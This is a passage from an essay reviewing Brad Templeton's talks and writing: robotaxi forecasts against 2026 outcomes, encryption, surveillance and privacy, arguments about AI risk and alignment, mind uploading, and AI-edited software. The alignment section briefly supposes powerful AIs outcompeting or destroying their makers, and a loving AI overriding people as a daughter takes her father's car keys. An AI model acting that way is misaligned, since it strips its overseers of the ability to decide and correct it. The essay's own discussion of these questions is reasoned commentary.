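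The role-play addressed a gap in the keynote, since a taxi driver's livelihood is easy to overlook in an argument about 1.2 million deaths. But SU sold the session to executives and investors, and an executive playing a taxi driver may not know what a real one would ask for. A real version of the debate later took place in San Francisco, and Templeton gave a separate talk on the city's fight with Cruise and Waymo.

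### The forecasts and the roads of 2026

Templeton gave several dates or rough periods, and enough time has passed to check most of them.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2013, London: robotaxis there on June 22, 2026 | Near miss: three companies were waiting for regulators |
| 2014, NEXT14: on the road within ten years | Right: the public could hail driverless cars in several US cities by 2024 |
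| 2014, Summit Europe: noticeable in the fleet in the 2020s | True in a few cities, not yet nationally |
| 2016, RNZ: "a matter of a few years" for cars, taxis, buses and trucks | Right for taxis in one area by 2020; driverless trucks in Texas by 2025 |

The ten-year forecast was fairly safe, since companies were already testing cars on city streets, but the London date was bolder. Templeton (2026), in *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars*, says he gave the date as a joke but based it on his real predictions, and calls it "impossibly spot on". That is too generous, because Waymo was still describing London as a plan in the autumn. Coming that close 13 years ahead was still impressive, though some of the accuracy must be luck. *Self driving car bets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the timing of robotaxis depended on so many chance events, including the pandemic,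 that everyone should have been very uncertain about it.

Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo now runs in 15 metropolitan areas. It gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier, though the total for the third quarter was 3% below the second. It has had more trouble on freeways, withdrawing from them in May after its cars entered construction zones and returning gradually from the end of July. On November 11, after more such incidents and one in which a car tried to pass a police traffic break, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned it from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, notes that it had offered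 freeway rides in only five of its areas.

Brooks remains skeptical. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he argues that the industry promised cars that drive themselves but delivered cars with remote staff and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he now considers that prediction settled because he doesn't believe Waymo can go from ten cities to fifty in a year. Waymo has already passed ten, but it would still have to more than triple its number of cities to reach fifty.

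On another point, Templeton predicted the future more accurately than Brooks. Brooks had expected a big city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031 to make room for driverless cars, and he concedes that this was too optimistic. Templeton's "first law" of robocars is that you have to drive on the road you're given, and Waymo's cars share the streets with human drivers.

Whether robocars are "noticeable in the fleet" depends on whether you look at one city or the whole country. Templeton said in 2025 that in San Francisco you would see a Waymo several times a minute. For the country, he suggested comparing miles traveled. Waymo keeps its fleet sizes secret, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's attempt to estimate them. If passengers take about 4 million trips a month, averaging 4.25 miles as in California, they ride about 200 million miles a year, or 0.007%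 of the 3 trillion miles that Americans travel by car. If rides keep growing by 50% a year, robotaxis will reach a tenth of that total around 2044.

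## Privacy, machine minds and the risks of AI

Templeton's regular courses at SU also covered two dangers of computing, weak security and the loss of privacy, which he often combined in a 45-minute session. When SU advertised his privacy talk, it conceded that exponential technologies "are not always positive". He discussed superhuman AI mostly outside these courses, in a newspaper interview, an essay and two talks that were more speculative.

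### Computer security

The security part took 15 to 25 minutes. Templeton explained why computer security fails and introduced public key cryptography, which, as Templeton notes in his catalogue, underlies the world's financial and data security. Each user has a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key. A message locked with the first opens only with the second. RSA, the best-known system of this kind, works as follows with toy numbers:

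1. The owner publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret.
2. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64 and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the coded message.
3. The owner works out 31⁷ and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret number, 7, so real systems typically use numbers more than 600 digits long. The same method, run in reverse, produces a signature that only the owner can make but anyone can check. Bitcoin depends on such signatures.

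The mathematics of encryption was ready long before most people benefited from it. Templeton explained the delay on a podcast hosted by the marketing consultant Stephan Spencer, apparently in 2022, since he mentions that Netflix was adding advertising that year. The first web software lacked encryption partly because the US government treated encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. The EFF fought those restrictions in court and won, but by then the web was large, and switching it to encryption took decades. Most web traffic is now encrypted, but most email is encrypted only while it travels between machines. Templeton blamed some of the delay on security experts, who he said would rather offer no protection than imperfect protection.

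Encrypting a connection keeps out eavesdroppers, but the company at the other end can still read whatever it receives. The privacy talk was about that access.

### Data that waits for better software

Templeton had worked out much of that talk before he joined SU. At the BIL conference in 2009, in remarks the web agency Newfangled quoted at length, he spoke on the evils of cloud computing, or keeping data on companies' computers instead of one's own. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search a person's home or papers. But Templeton said the courts had ruled that it doesn't apply to data held by a third party, so people who moved their files from a home computer to Facebook's were erasing a line from the Bill of Rights. Separate laws gave some protection to email and to medical and banking records. He accepted that people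 might decide to make this change, but he didn't want them to do it "casually".

His account is now a little too sweeping. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get records of a phone's past locations from the phone company. But the ruling was narrow and left the general rule in place.

On Spencer's podcast, Templeton said he wanted to change how the cloud works. He recalled that people used to keep their data at home and get their programs on floppy disks. A similar arrangement would restore the legal protection, but every household would have to defend its own computer, and many would do it worse than Google does.

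He was also worried about data that nobody could analyze yet. McCullagh (2003), in *Brad Templeton on surveillance column*, published an early version of this warning, which Templeton had sent to his mailing list. "The computer that is watching you just hasn't been born quite yet," Templeton wrote. Software at the time was poor at recognizing faces, but storage had become cheap enough to keep whatever the cameras recorded. He expected that, with Moore's law, computers would later become powerful enough to search the old recordings and trace where a person had been.

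By 2009 he was calling these future searches "time traveling robots from the future". He said they were worth fearing because later generations may condemn things that people now do openly, and because technology built in a free society ends up in unfree ones too. If members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government suppresses, had been on Facebook, the police could have found them all by following their friend lists.

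This applies SU's exponential argument to a harm. Suppose searching a video archive costs $1 million today, and the cost halves every two years. In twenty years the same search will cost about $1,000. A person who feels safe because nobody would spend $1 million on them is relying on a price that will fall while the recording still exists.

The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar argument about existing AI in *AI and Spying* (2026). He writes that mass spying has always needed human labor, and that censors who search for particular words are easy to evade. Current AI can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic and report who is talking about what. Templeton's examples were mostly about recognizing faces and voices. His warning has held up well, but it was too narrow, because software can now also interpret the meaning of what people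 say.

### The haystack

The privacy talk at SU included the story of Edward Snowden, the contractor who in 2013 leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Today's Surveillance Society Is Way Beyond Orwellian*, a video he made as SU's track chair, Templeton argued that governments and big companies had turned the internet into a surveillance apparatus, which its builders hadn't intended. The agencies said they had to find a needle in a haystack, so they were looking at the entire haystack. Templeton thought a free society should limit its police even though some guilty people will then get away. He also wanted people to stop assuming that they must give up privacy to get security, since with more effort they can sometimes have both.

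The last two points conflict, because letting guilty people get away reduces security. But the reduction may be small. Suppose 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are planning an attack, and a screening program classifies 99% of people correctly, guilty or innocent. It will flag 2,970 plotters and about 3 million innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those it flags is guilty. This is a standard argument against mass screening for rare crimes, but AI weakens it. Human agents could never investigate 3 million people. A program that read all their messages might clear most of them, but only by searching innocent people's lives more closely.

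### Surveillance City

In a workshop of 45 to 60 minutes, participants role-played a political debate over whether a future city should put cameras everywhere. To reduce crime and terrorism, AI would identify every face and link each person's movements to their social networks and online activity. Groups played the police, spies, the poor, the counterculture and the mafia. Templeton wanted people to understand other viewpoints, and he reports that they generally had fun. SU offered the session to anyone who wanted to explore "the dark side and the politics" of AI and surveillance.

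The mafia was a clever choice because criminals also want privacy, so anyone who opposes the cameras has to explain why they are on the same side as the mob. The counterculture shows the opposite problem, since its members may have committed no crime and still have reason to hide from a future government.

However, the question of whether to install the system is cruder than Templeton's own analysis. If the danger lies in what later software can do with old recordings, the risk depends heavily on how long the city keeps them. Deleting footage after a week is much less risky than keeping it for thirty years. A group could have proposed a time limit, but the exercise as described doesn't prompt anyone to do so.

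### "Your only choice is to build it better"

People use AI for surveillance, but Leslie D'Monte, interviewing Templeton for the Indian newspaper Mint, asked whether he shared the fears of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that intelligent robots could rule mankind. The Afflictor blog post *You Have To Accept That AI Technology Is Just Too Valuable* reproduces his answer without a date. In Afflictor's list of posts about Templeton, it appears just above one on a cross-country test drive from the spring of 2015, so the interview is probably later than that. According to INK's *A look back at SU India Summit 2016*, he spoke at an SU conference in Mumbai in February 2016, and the interview may have taken place then.

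Templeton said he understood the fears, but he thought the risk was one "we cannot avoid". His argument has three steps:

1. AI is too valuable and too useful to leave unbuilt.
2. If one country doesn't build it, people elsewhere will.
3. The only choice left is to build it better than they do.

The first step alone gives little support to Templeton's claim that we have little choice. People do give up valuable things when the danger is great enough, and a society could build AI for medicine or driving without building a machine that surpasses people at everything. The claim therefore depends on the second step.

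Templeton told his Indian interviewer that if America or India held back, the AI would come from China or Pakistan. A speaker in Beijing or Karachi could make the same argument with the names reversed, and each side would then hurry because of the other. The argument shows that it may be useless for one country to stop alone, but it doesn't rule out several countries agreeing to slow down together.

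Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, hopes for such an agreement. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described a future in which countries coordinate and use checks built into hardware to make sure everyone keeps to the deal. He wasn't replying to Templeton, but his plan bears on the second step, because a country that can verify what its rivals are doing has less reason to race them. The idea is plausible because the largest AI systems need huge numbers of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. But a government might conceal some of them or find methods that need fewer, and Kokotajlo put the odds of this future at only 25 to 30%. Templeton may well be right about what will happen, but he was wrong to present it as the only possibility.

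The third step also has a gap. Suppose three groups are each building a powerful AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If a fourth, more careful group joins them with a 5% risk, the total rises to about 31%. Building a better AI makes the world safer only if it replaces the worse ones, protects people from them, or helps their makers learn to be more careful. "Better" could also mean more capable rather than safer, and a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals may have to skip some of the work that would make its system safe.

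### Children of the mind

Templeton's idea of a better AI was partly about emotion. He was comfortable with machines surpassing us, because many parents have children who grow up to be more intelligent than they are. He hoped to create "children of the mind" who would "still love us the way children love their parents".

By 2019 he had made this part of a talk on the future of humanity. The talk covered AI alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act as people intend or in people's interest. Templeton asked whether AIs would be property, which he equated with slavery, or free beings. He also asked what would make them good slaves if they were property, and what would stop them from outcompeting or destroying their makers if they were free. In his catalogue, he suggests that the answer "may be in Lennonism" and adds that this is not a typo.

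He explained the pun in an essay for Elon University four years later. In *AIs should be trained on 'Lennonism'*, Templeton (2023) prescribed John Lennon's line "All you need is love" for machines with a will of their own. He didn't expect to need it soon. He thought that in 2040 people might still own very capable AIs that had no will, and that the main questions until then would be about what the owners did with them.

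The philosopher Michael Prinzing had already used the same lyric in the title of a paper, *Friendly Superintelligent AI: All You Need Is Love* (2018). Prinzing starts from the problem that most goals we could give a powerful AI have perverse solutions. In a well-known example, a machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyze their faces into a grin. He proposes instructing the AI to love humanity instead, which is appealing because someone who loves you wouldn't be satisfied with the grin.

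The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), an essay he deliberately wrote without hedges, he argues that alignment is "not about loving humanity; it's about robust reasonable compliance". One reason to prefer compliance is that people often disobey those they love. A daughter who loves her father may still take away his car keys. She may be right, but he no longer gets to decide, and if all of humanity were in his position, it would have nobody to appeal to.

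Compliance has the opposite weakness, because an obedient machine is only as good as its owner. The police in Surveillance City would welcome an AI that carried out every reasonable instruction. Templeton's essay suggests obedience while AIs are property and love once they have a will, but it is hard to tell when an AI has a will. As Templeton's own comparison with slavery should remind us, an owner who profits from treating a machine as property has a strong reason not to notice that it wants something.

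His comparison with children also leaves out why children love their parents. Children inherit an evolved capacity for attachment and depend on their parents for years. An AI has neither unless its training supplies a substitute, and its makers would need some way to tell love from a good imitation of it. They would also have to decide whom it should love. Children who love their own parents don't automatically love other people's, and a machine that loved only the staff of one company would offer little reassurance to everyone else.

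### Copyable people

Templeton went furthest from business advice in his talk on copyable people, which he places outside the mainstream SU curriculum. He imagined a world with uploaded people, whose minds run on computers, or with AIs as smart as humans, either of which could be copied like a program. He asked what mind and consciousness are, and introduced patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information, so an exact copy preserves the person. A patternist should be content to use the transporter in *Star Trek*, which vaporizes Captain Kirk's body and builds a duplicate on the planet below.

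Templeton's catalogue lists these topics without giving his answers, so the arguments here are the standard ones in philosophy, and he may have used others. Supporters of patternism usually begin with the fact that the body's matter changes constantly while the person remains, as the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* points out. They conclude that we must be a pattern and not a particular collection of atoms. The foundation adds that a cochlear implant already replaces a small part of a deaf person's nervous system with technology. Neither point quite shows that Kirk would survive the transporter, because the body replaces its atoms a few at a time while it keeps working, whereas the transporter destroys his whole body and builds another elsewhere.

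In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines surgeons replacing 1% of a brain each month with circuits that do the same job. This thought experiment favors the patternist view, because if no single month's operation ends the person, the same person is still there after 100 months, with none of the original brain left.

The harder case is a transporter that builds the duplicate but fails to vaporize the original. There are now two Kirks, one on the ship and one on the planet, and within seconds they have different memories. They can't both be the same individual. Most people would say the one on the ship is the real Kirk, and he would surely object to being vaporized to correct the fault. But if the duplicate isn't Kirk while the original lives, it is hard to see how killing the original could make the duplicate Kirk. Chalmers takes this argument seriously as well, and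 concludes that gradual replacement is the safest way to upload.

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, answers by distinguishing a type from a token. *Hamlet* is a type, and each printed copy is a token, so burning one copy destroys that token but not the play. Walker accepts that uploading loses the token, but argues that a person may reasonably accept that loss to save the type. This is a sensible answer for a dying patient with no other options, but much less attractive for a healthy Kirk, who could travel by shuttle instead.

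Copying would cause trouble even if everyone agreed about identity. If every copy had a vote, a person who doubled their number twenty times would have 1,048,576 votes. If one copy robbed a bank the day after the split, the others would remember the same childhood but not the crime, and a court would have to decide whether any of them shared the guilt. A copy made to do an afternoon's work might object to being deleted afterward, even though a patternist could say that this destroys only an afternoon's memories.

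The same arithmetic makes the free beings of Templeton's 2019 talk more worrying. People need about two decades to raise a child, while a computer can duplicate a program as fast as it can copy the file, so even AIs that loved us could crowd us out by their numbers.

### Software that changes on request

Templeton's recent writing on AI is more practical. On November 25, 2026, he opened a new section of his blog for AI other than self-driving cars. In *AI and open source upend the idea of "user interface"*, Templeton (2026) argues that menus, dialog boxes and configuration files are becoming obsolete because a language model can identify a program's options and set them for the user. With open-source software, whose code anyone may alter, the user can also tell the AI to add new features.

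He writes that he has had this "superpower" for 50 years as a programmer but seldom used it. Changing somebody else's program meant learning how it worked, fixing the errors he introduced and then maintaining the new feature. Now everyone can do it, and he says he doesn't resent that his skill is no longer rare. He still sees value in skilled people who design whole systems. He expects software makers to respond by offering more places where an AI can attach new functions, and perhaps by not documenting any settings.

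The AI in this post is property in the sense of his 2023 essay, a capable tool that does what its user asks. In the video about Snowden, he had objected that film studios and governments wanted to lock down people's computers so that the owners couldn't fully control them. AI gives owners a good deal of control by rewriting any open-source program on request. But most people use the best language models on a company's servers. Unless they run a model at home, they have to show that company which programs they use and what they want to do with them, and the company can keep a record.
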